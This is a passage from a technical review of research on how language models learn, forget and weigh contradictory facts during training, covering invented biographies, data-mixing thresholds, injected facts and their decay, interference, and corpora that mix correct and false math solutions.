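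An uneven distribution is a disadvantage later in training, because the model learns the rarest people last. Unevenness therefore helped most when the plateau would otherwise have taken up much of training, as with a large population or a short run. Unevenness may also partly explain why adding well-covered "celebrities" helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model answer questions about everyone else.

Zucchet and colleagues got still better results by changing the distribution during training, starting with a subset of the people and then switching to all of them. With 128,000 people, this gave an accuracy of 94.9%. As a check, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It learned them almost perfectly, but that amounts to 63.3% of the full 128,000, so the gain did not come just from having fewer people to learn.

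### Adding new people to a trained model

Training a model on new people can damage what it has stored about the people it learned first. Zucchet and colleagues took the model trained on 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, although the model retained some of the original facts.

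Part of the difficulty is that, from about the time the model begins to recall real attributes, it also confidently gives incorrect ones for names that are not in its training data. Fine-tuning has to undo these predictions, which seems to disturb the stored facts as well. The attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, so the recall circuits were probably intact. A tiny network with no attention layers, trained to match random keys with values, lost its old associations in a similar way. Together, these results suggest that new entries corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers.

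Mixing the original biographies back into the fine-tuning data did not prevent the initial drop, but it reduced the final loss and helped the model recover. Fine-tuning on people who already appeared in the corpus, but rarely, did not cause such a collapse. In one test, accuracy on 120,000 of these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### Biographies as a small share of web text

Ordinary corpora contain far more than biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch. The table shows the average accuracy of a 70-million-parameter model over three runs, each using biographies of 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens. Random guessing would score 0.4%.

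| Biographies' share of the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Model size had a similar threshold. When Gu and colleagues held the share fixed and increased the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly to over 60%. Smaller models could learn the biographies when the share was larger.

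The small models had enough storage capacity. These attributes for 320,000 people amount to about 18 million bits by Allen-Zhu and Li's method, and a 70-million-parameter model could hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens, which gave each biography about 3,000 exposures. They then measured how many steps the model needed to reach a target accuracy at each share. Above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the steps, as one would expect if only total exposures mattered. Below 40%, the steps increased much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as even an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares predicted.

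### The capacity-allocation argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as a knapsack, in which each unit of capacity goes to whatever reduces the average loss most. If biographies make up a share *r* of the text and each fact has frequency *p* within the biographies, using one more bit of capacity to store these facts lowers the average loss by *rp*.

Web text has diminishing returns. If its loss for a model of capacity *M* is C + A·M^(−α), the pattern usually seen when models get larger, one more bit spent on web text lowers the average loss by (1 − r)·α·A·M^(−α−1). This gain is large for a small model and shrinks as the model grows. A model that makes the best use of its capacity stores nothing about the biographies until the gain from web text has fallen to *rp*. That happens at

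M_threshold = [(1 − r)·α·A / (r·p)]^(1/(α+1)).

Every fact in the set is equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point, which is why accuracy rises so sharply. Rearranged for a single fact whose overall frequency is f = *rp*, and for small *r*, the formula becomes

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

To test this, Gu and colleagues made some people appear much more often than others in the training data and found, for each model size, the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.28, based on how the loss on web text fell with model size. They found a similar relationship between model size and the popularity of facts in public models.

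The threshold in mixing share also appeared in Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. This extends the pattern to more realistic sizes, but it supports the allocation argument less strongly, because that argument assumes a fully trained model. To save computing time, the 2.8-billion model was trained on only 2 billion tokens, with 20,000 biographies, and the 6.9-billion model on 1 billion tokens, with 10,000. In runs that short, a low share also means few exposures in total.

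A stronger test discards some of the biographies while keeping their share of the text constant, so each remaining person appears more often. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 20% of the text, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was 0.4%. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the people, accuracy over the full 1.28 million rose to 23.5%, so the model had learned nearly everyone they kept. Keeping 56% of the people gave 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% gave only 1.2%, even though each person appeared just a tenth less often than in the 56% run.

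A related experiment used real Wikipedia biographies and added compressed entries that contained only a name, birth date and occupation. Such entries state a fact in fewer tokens, so the same share of the text contains more exposures. The model learned 4 times as many facts when the entries amounted to 10% of the original biographies' length, and 20 times as many at 30%.

Discarding facts can help even without a separate body of web text. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that when a corpus contains more facts than a model can hold, the model stores fewer than its capacity allows, and the shortfall is larger when some facts are much more frequent than others. They used the training loss to select a smaller set of facts from Wikipedia with more even frequencies. A 110-million-parameter model trained on this selection memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities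 as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

### Total exposures, frequency and share

In one experiment, 1,000 exposures fill a model's storage capacity, while in another, 3,000 have no effect. These results are compatible because the frequency of exposure matters as well as the total. If *N* people share a fraction *r* of the training text, and each biography is *L* tokens long, then each person has r/(N·L) exposures per token of training. Multiplying this frequency by the length of the run in tokens gives the total. A longer run raises the total without changing the frequency, while adding people lowers the frequency even if *r* stays the same.

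| Experiment | Biographies' share of the text | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, main runs | 100% | total exposures per person (100 or 1,000) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, junk runs | 12.5% useful | total exposures, and what filled the rest |
| Zucchet and colleagues | 100% | exposures per step, through the number of people and the evenness of the distribution |
| Gu and colleagues, main runs | 10 to 45% | share, and with it exposures per token |
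| Gu and colleagues, long runs | 20% | total exposures |
| Gu and colleagues, discarded biographies | 20% | exposures per token, at a constant share |

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that how often each biography appears per training token matters more than the biographies' share of the training data. The biographies are about 100 tokens long, judging by the number of passes reported. For the 410-million-parameter model with all 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share, or 2.3 exposures per person per billion tokens, and about 80% at a 40% share, or 3.1 exposures. In the runs with discarded biographies, the share stayed fixed, but accuracy still jumped between 2.5 and 2.8 exposures per billion tokens, within the same range. Changing the batch size, which alters the exposures per step but not per token, made little difference.

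The plateau and the threshold can look the same at a single checkpoint, since accuracy is near zero in both. Zucchet and colleagues' plateau ended after a few more exposures, because their model had nothing else to learn and only had to build its recall circuits. Gu and colleagues' model also had to learn web text, and its accuracy never rose when the synthetic facts were a small share of the training data. A very long plateau is hard to rule out, but their model had 3,000 exposures, about a hundred times as many as Zucchet and colleagues' model had in its whole default run.

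It is less obvious why longer training repaired most of the damage from junk biographies but did not help at a 20% share of web text. The allocation argument suggests an explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. Facts about people who rarely reappear are not worth storing, so junk slows learning without permanently taking up capacity. Web text is full of recurring patterns, and a small model can keep using capacity on them indefinitely.

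The argument also assumes that training finds the best use of the weights, in which case the spacing of exposures should make no difference. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found that spacing does matter when they injected artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, into the pretraining of OLMo models. At the same overall frequency, task loss was higher when the model saw 100 examples together every 100 batches than when it saw one example in every batch.

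In a simpler simulation by Huang and colleagues, small models learned something about a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on common tasks. Larger models retained enough to build on the next time the task appeared. A small model may therefore fail to learn a rare item, even if it has the capacity to store it, because other updates keep overwriting what it learned. The simulation used tasks rather than facts, but Chang and colleagues infer a similar limit for facts whose exposures are too far apart.

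## Invented facts injected into partly trained models: gain and forgetting

Gu and colleagues found that a small model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely in its training data, however long it trains. Injection experiments can measure step by step what happens to a fact between exposures, which accuracy scores like theirs do not show.

Chang and colleagues continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting each from three checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each batch contained 2,048 sequences, or 4.2 million tokens. GPT-4 wrote the 120 injected passages, such as one about the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. The models trained on 40 of the passages once, 40 as ten identical copies and 40 as ten paraphrases. They then trained on ordinary text for about 1,500 steps.

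Each passage had five probes that used its exact wording, five that reworded those, and five that combined information from several sentences. One of the exact probes stated that Mars underwent reform under "Zorgon's leadership".

The researchers defined two measures, both based on ℓ, the log probability of the correct answer. The immediate gain, which they call effectivity, is

gain = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure),

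where the peak is the highest value in the 50 steps after the exposure. Retention, which they call retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(start)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(start)].

Here "start" means just before the first exposure. R is 1 at the peak and 0 once the model has lost the whole gain.

### The gain from each exposure

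With ten exposures, the model lost less in the 100 steps between exposures than it had just gained, so the gains accumulated. The first exposure had the largest effect, and the later ones had smaller, roughly equal effects. Gains were largest on the exact probes and smallest on those that combined several sentences. Duplicates produced larger gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe, even the reworded ones.

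The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained no more per exposure than the one at 170 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls during pretraining and could have hidden an improvement. But the result was the same when Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at one constant rate. They suggest that models trained on more text know more facts because they have had more exposures to more facts, rather than because they learn more from each exposure.

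A larger experiment supports the idea that gains add up. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with thousands of documents inserted, most of them real. They paired similar documents and randomly chose one of each pair to insert. The control was the developers' own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions. One exposure to a new document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average by the end of the run, relative to the document left out. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect was almost proportional to the number of exposures.

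### How the gain decays

Chang and colleagues found that retention falls in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a log(t₂/t₁).

The decay constant *a* is the slope of that line, and a larger value means faster forgetting. These are the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Checkpoint | Probes | Duplicates | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | Exact | 0.26 | 0.20 |
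| | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| | Combined | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion tokens | Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | Combined | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | Exact | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | Reworded | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Combined | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The researchers write "log" without a base, but the base must be 10 to fit their other figures. For duplicates and exact probes at the middle checkpoint, they estimate that retention reaches zero when the log of the number of tokens is 11.02. In base 10, that is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of one batch. A constant of 0.25 therefore means that the model loses a quarter of its peak gain each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold.

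For example, suppose ten duplicates raise the probability of an answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. According to the fitted line, the model retains 60% of the gain in log probability after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000, so the probability falls to about 1 in 630 and then to about 1 in 2,000.

In this example, every tenfold increase in time divides the probability by about 3.2, so it is proportional to *t* to the power −0.5. This is probably why Chang and colleagues describe forgetting as a power law. Retention itself falls with the logarithm of time rather than as a power law. Their fitted line reaches zero, which a power law never does.

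Paraphrases had the smaller decay constant, meaning slower forgetting, in seven of the nine comparisons. The clearest exception is on combined probes at the late checkpoint, where the model forgot paraphrases faster. At its middle checkpoint, the 1-billion-parameter model also forgot paraphrases slightly faster on exact and reworded probes.

Even where the constants favor paraphrases, the difference in retention is small over the measured period. For exact probes at the 7-billion-parameter model's middle checkpoint, the fitted lines give 35% retention after 1,000 steps for duplicates and 37% for paraphrases. The researchers report that duplicates and paraphrases ended with similar gains, but when both lose about two-thirds of their gains, the gap between them shrinks by about the same proportion. These results only weakly support their suggestion that removing duplicates from a corpus helps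 by slowing forgetting.

The late checkpoint's lower constants for duplicates are due to its lower learning rate. When all three checkpoints trained at the same rate, the constant for duplicates and exact probes was 0.29 at the early checkpoint and 0.35 at the late one.

Chang and colleagues also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, which made each injected passage a larger share of its batch. The gain per exposure rose, but the model forgot faster. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant for duplicates and exact probes rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the estimated point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of that drop occurs because each step covers one-sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the point of complete loss fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. These runs also began with a reset optimizer (the software that computes weight updates from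 recent gradients), which made the first steps unstable.

### Exposures that are too far apart

Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold from these lines. If exposures to a fact are further apart than this threshold, the model loses the whole gain from one before the next arrives. The probability it assigns to the answer then never rises high enough for it to give that answer, however long it trains. This could explain why models do badly on facts that few documents mention.

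The threshold is an extrapolation. The researchers followed the models for about 6 billion tokens after the injections, but their estimates of complete loss for the 7-billion-parameter model range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the slope. If the decay constant in the example above fell from 0.25 to 0.20 after the measured period, complete loss would take twice as long, about 210 billion tokens. The researchers caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies with the kind of fact.

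Their fitted line also suggests that spacing has a gradual effect. If each exposure adds the same gain, and each gain decays separately with a constant of 0.25, the total levels off when exposures are spaced at a tenth of the threshold. Just before each new exposure, the remaining earlier gains add up to only 0.86 times the gain from one exposure. At a hundredth of the threshold, they add up to 10.5 times the gain from one exposure.

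A model could therefore fail to learn many facts that recur at intervals well below the threshold. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about people who appeared once every 400 million tokens. For the middle and late checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, Chang and colleagues estimate complete forgetting only after 13 to 135 billion tokens. The two experiments differ in many ways, but an interval shorter than the estimated threshold does not guarantee that a model will learn a fact.

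Experiments with longer runs confirm that models lose most of the gain from an isolated exposure, but they don't show that models lose all of it. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps retained at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of the run, more than 40 billion tokens later. The learning rate fell to zero over the run, which probably slowed forgetting near the end.

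Testing only the final model can hide this forgetting. *Pythia* (2023) reports that a text's position in the training data did not affect whether a model memorized it. Banaei and colleagues also found that timing made little difference at the final checkpoint, although earlier checkpoints showed large losses. The learning rate was higher when the model saw the early documents, which would make the initial gain larger, but the model then had longer to forget them.

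In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models memorized a text less well in the larger corpus, where the same number of copies are five times as far apart on average. In separate runs that inserted texts only during particular phases of training, models could forget texts that did not appear again.

Some evidence counts against a strict threshold, at least for exact wording. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines sequences that Pythia models can continue word for word, including some with at most five copies in the training data. Five copies spread evenly through Pythia's roughly 300 billion training tokens would be 60 billion tokens apart. However, the copies may have been closer together, and the corpus may have contained near-copies.

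Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tried to measure how much exposure a model needs to learn a fact. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, including paraphrases of four of Chang and colleagues' passages. Every 1,000 steps, their software tested the model and adjusted the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about the passages, and paraphrases of each passage made up about 0.003% of the training data. A smaller share might have been enough, because the software reduced the number of paraphrases whenever the model learned faster than a preset schedule.

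If forgetting is fast at first and then slows, it makes sense to repeat a fact at short intervals and then at longer ones. *FOREVER* (2026) supports this for models that learn new tasks one after another and periodically retrain on old data. With the same amount of repeated data, widening intervals gave better results than equal or shrinking ones. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a flashcard scheduling method to continued pretraining and schedules each example's next repetition based on how well the model currently predicts it.

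### Do later checkpoints learn less?

While Chang and colleagues found that further pretraining did not increase the gain from an exposure, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, report that later checkpoints are worse at acquiring new facts. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as a store of facts. Each of these layers computes a set of coefficients from its input and uses them to weight a sum of stored vectors. To measure how evenly a model uses these vectors, the researchers average the size of each coefficient over many tokens and rescale the averages to sum to 1. If the results are p₁, p₂ and so on, the layer's entropy is

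H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. It is high when the model uses many vectors about equally and low when it uses mainly a few. In OLMo models of both sizes, it fell steadily during pretraining. A vector with a larger coefficient receives a larger update, so Kim and colleagues propose that late in pretraining, new facts keep overwriting the same small set of vectors.

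They tested this by training OLMo checkpoints on 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts mixed with passages from Chang and colleagues. In the table, the gain is the relative improvement in average log probability on the probe sentences, and the benchmark loss is the relative fall in the average score on six general tests. The results are for the 1-billion-parameter model at two learning rates:

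| Pretraining steps | Gain at 0.0004 | Benchmark loss at 0.0004 | Gain at 0.0001 | Benchmark loss at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 369,000 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 554,000 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| 738,000 | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

Later checkpoints forgot more at both learning rates. They also learned new facts less well at the higher rate, but this decline almost disappeared at the lower one. The higher rate was well above the rate at which OLMo's pretraining ended, and the sudden increase may have damaged the late checkpoints. For comparison, Chang and colleagues resumed their late 1-billion-parameter checkpoint at a learning rate of 0.00023.

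Another difference is that Chang and colleagues measured the gain shortly after each exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of a run. A late checkpoint could gain as much from each exposure as an early one and still retain less. When the final checkpoint was trained on a passage only once, its log probability on the probes ended up lower than before the run.

The link to knowledge entropy is less certain. Its correlation with learning across checkpoints was 0.94, but both declined during pretraining, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Kim and colleagues also increased the weights behind the less active half of the coefficients in the final checkpoint. It then learned more and forgot less, which is better evidence of a causal link. However, it still did worse than an unmodified checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, and the same change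 made earlier checkpoints perform worse after further training.

### Facts that contradict common knowledge

How long a model remembers a fact may also depend on how surprising the fact is. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five paragraph-length facts that contradict common knowledge, with 200 wordings of each. One was that mammals arrived on Earth 79 million years ago. For comparison, they also wrote mundane paragraphs that used the same keywords plausibly, and scrambled the words of the originals. They inserted these texts while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a Google model, to follow instructions.

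The model still predicted keywords from the contradictory facts 10,000 steps after the last exposure, but it forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much faster. Ten exposures were enough for it to retain some of the keywords that long. Scrambled text is also hard to predict, so surprise alone does not explain why the model retained the contradictory facts longer.

The contradictory facts also affected answers to unrelated questions. After training on the fact about mammals, the model also used the number 79 for their running speed and for the distance they traveled.

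Five facts are a small sample, and the training was unlike pretraining. Each batch had two examples, so an inserted fact made up half of its batch. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, it was a small part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048. The 10,000 steps that followed covered 20,000 examples, fewer than in ten OLMo batches.

### Interference between similar subjects

Learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found with invented people. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions, half about facts the model already knew and half about facts it did not. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed stable when the training questions covered only facts it already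 knew.

To find the cause of the forgetting, the researchers taught the model to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points, but with random identifiers it never fell by more than 4. A shortage of storage would have caused similar forgetting in both cases.

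The researchers then created two intermediate sets by replacing parts of the realistic names with random tokens. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities. Each set had 10,000 new facts:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
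| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a model of associative memory, in which one matrix *W* stores every fact. Each subject has a vector *k*, its key, and each answer has a vector *u*. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies *W* by the subject's key and picks the answer whose vector best matches the result. Training on a new fact adds a term to *W* that contains the new subject's key. For an old subject, the score of any answer then changes by

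η × (effect on that answer) × (k_new · k_old),

where η is the learning rate and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for Greece also rises when the question is about Milan, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once Greece has the higher score. A random identifier has a key that overlaps less with Milan's, so it does less damage.

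With many new facts, these small changes accumulate. The chance of forgetting an old fact rises with

η√(S/d) / m,

where S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject, d is the length of the keys, and m is the margin by which the correct answer originally led. Facts that a model knows more confidently should therefore survive longer, and a higher learning rate should cause more forgetting. The benchmark losses that Kim and colleagues measured at their two learning rates fit the second prediction.

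The formula predicts which facts a model is more likely to forget, but not how quickly it forgets them, so it does not explain the logarithmic decay that Chang and colleagues found. It also comes from fine-tuning experiments, and some of the lost accuracy may occur because the model fails to retrieve facts it still stores.

Kaplan and colleagues studied new facts about new subjects. When a text contradicts an old fact, such as a person's birthplace, the subject is the same and the overlap is as large as it can be. If their account also holds here, each exposure to one birthplace directly weakens the model's preference for the other.

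## Models trained from scratch on contradictory corpora

A model trained from scratch on two versions of a fact has no earlier answer for either version to displace, so its final probabilities depend only on the contradictory texts and on how training works. Training from scratch is therefore a good test of frequency matching, where each version's probability equals its share of the training statements.

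Krestnikov ran such a test with 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. For example, one problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, the wrong solution has a mistake at some step and might end in 2x + 11. In the corpus with consistent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type use the same false rule. If that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer here is 2x + 5.

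### Scoring a solution against every possible error

Krestnikov's main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …]

The sum includes every wrong solution the error generator could have written for that problem, about 12 on average, but only one of them is in the corpus. That wrong solution and the correct one each appear once, so frequency matching gives a share of exactly 0.500, regardless of how many errors are possible.

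Suppose the generator could have written four wrong answers to the problem above, and the corpus contains one of them, 2x + 11. A model that has memorized both the correct and the wrong solution gives each a probability of 50%, so the share is 50%. Another model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 12.5% to each wrong one, so the share is still 50%. But if the comparison includes only 2x + 11, the correct answer gets 50 / 62.5, or 80%, and is counted as the more probable of the two. If the same happens on every problem, the model's pair accuracy is 100%, even though it gives correct solutions no more probability than their frequency in the corpus.

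This effect accounts for most of the gap between the 87.4% pair accuracy and the 59.0% share of Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, which beat frequency matching by only nine points.

### Random errors and consistent errors

The table shows results for four model sizes, each averaged over four runs:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent errors |
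|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The low shares for small models with random errors may reflect poor arithmetic rather than a preference for false solutions. A model that is bad at arithmetic gives some probability to many wrong answers, including ones it has never seen, and all of them count against the correct one. Krestnikov estimated the size of this bias by training models on a related set of problems with no errors. The correct share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure could therefore hide a small preference for correct solutions in the smaller models.

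A second corpus, in which the correct and incorrect solutions belonged to different problems, gave almost the same share at 86 million parameters (59.4%). Models trained on this corpus already preferred correct solutions at 12 million parameters.

With consistent errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The shares just below 50% are mostly due to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

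When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions in the training data, the smallest model usually favored the errors. It favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. Each problem had only one false solution in these runs, so spreading probability over many errors cannot have inflated the figures.

When the training data contained four random errors for every correct solution, and all solutions had equal length, the 86-million-parameter models answered correctly 31.4% of the time, compared with the 20% that frequency matching predicts. The 31.4% figure is an average of only two runs.

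### Errors the model can predict

A model that has learned the false rule behind a consistent error can predict the wrong answer to a new problem. To test whether this predictability matters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the method of choosing among them. In one corpus, the choice was random. In another, Krestnikov used the last digit of one number in the problem to select an offset from a table of ten, then added it to the correct product. For example, if 4 selects an offset of 6, the wrong answer is 6 too high whenever that number ends in 4. In other corpora, the choice depended on more digits, which made the rule harder to learn.

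The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on problems that were not in their training data. The table shows the results at 474 million parameters. Frequency matching would give between 50% and 51.3%.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
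| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

Making the errors learnable lowered the correct share from about 55% to about 43%. The share also fell from above 50% to below 50% at every larger size.

The models still preferred the correct answer to the wrong answer that the digit selects, giving it about 64% of the two answers' combined probability. Together, the two figures imply that the correct answer held roughly 43% of the total probability, the selected wrong answer 24%, and the other possible errors the remaining third. A model that had fully learned the digit rule and matched frequencies would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the selected wrong answer, so these models seem to have learned the rule only in part.

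The low share may also reflect less confidence in the arithmetic itself. The two corpora contained different problems, so one may have taught multiplication better than the other. This can't be tested, because Krestnikov had deleted the model weights and kept only ratios of probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that correct solutions lose their advantage when errors are learnable, but weaker evidence that models shift toward the false system.

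### The compression explanation

The paper's title refers to a hypothesis about why correct solutions might have an advantage. A model that minimizes its prediction loss also finds a short encoding of its training data. One compact set of rules produces all the correct solutions, but the model must store random errors one by one, so a model with limited capacity should favor the correct solutions. Errors that follow a consistent false rule can be encoded just as compactly, so correct solutions should have no advantage over them.

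If this is right, more complicated false systems should lose more probability to the correct answer. Krestnikov tested this in two ways, and both tests failed. In the first, the corpus used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. These are the results for the 3.5-million-parameter model:

| False rules per problem type | Pair accuracy | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
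| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Pair accuracy jumped when the number of rules went from one to two, but the correct share did not change, so the jump came entirely from the model dividing its probability between two false answers. An earlier version of the paper had presented this jump as its main evidence for compression.

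The other test used a single false rule that added an offset from a table, and varied the number of offsets from 1 to 64. A longer table takes more capacity to store. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every offset in the table. A model that has not learned the table spreads its probability over many offsets, so each one gets only a small part of it.

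Krestnikov therefore withdrew the earlier claim and now describes compression as "motivation, not a measured mechanism". The version with one offset is also an exception to the finding on consistent errors. It applied the same false rule to every problem, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at all four sizes. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but the paper has no tested explanation for the difference.

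### From mathematics to birthplaces

These results may not apply to arbitrary facts, such as birthplaces, which no rule determines. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which a model can predict by learning the underlying rules. For example, it is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523, while what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary.

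In Krestnikov's corpora, each correct solution helps the model solve the other problems. Thousands of texts therefore support the correct answer to any one problem, while a random error has support only from the text that contains it. But if one text gives an invented person's birthplace as Oslo and another gives Turin, texts about other people don't make either city more likely. The nine-point advantage may come entirely from this shared support. If it does, a model trained on contradictory arbitrary facts should produce each version in proportion to how often it appears in the corpus.

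Krestnikov's closest test replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the consistent version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they had no preference for the truth. The enumerated score does not work for random replacements. Even paragraphs with only one name to replace had 2,764 alternatives on average, and a model trained only on the original text gave the correct name 5.6% of the total probability.

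Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a network of facts and simulated sources that each had some of the facts wrong, with errors chosen independently. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs from all the sources. The model had already trained on ordinary text, which contained none of the invented facts.

When the researchers sampled answers from the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to that of the individual sources, as frequency matching predicts. Greedy answers were much more accurate. With 100 sources that each gave the correct value for only 20% of the facts, greedy accuracy was over 80%, because the errors were split among many values.

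A majority vote works only when sources' errors are independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real sources often share misconceptions. In another of their experiments, sources wrote more often about subjects they knew well. With enough such sources, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source was right about only 1% of the facts. Frequency can explain this result too, since sources that mostly keep to what they know write fewer false statements.

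### How a model learns to separate true statements from false ones

A model could do better than frequency matching if something in the text indicated whether a statement was likely to be false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used named sources as this signal in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They trained a small transformer on equations with invented operators. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly labeled one of them true. Each equation began with the name of one of four sources.

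In one corpus, two sources nearly always used the operators' true meanings and the other two nearly always used the false ones. A linear probe on the model's activations could predict whether the model's next answer would be true, even for operators the probe had not been trained on. The probe did worse in another corpus, where each source was truthful about a different set of operators. The general signal for truth seems to depend on the same sources being reliable across many subjects.

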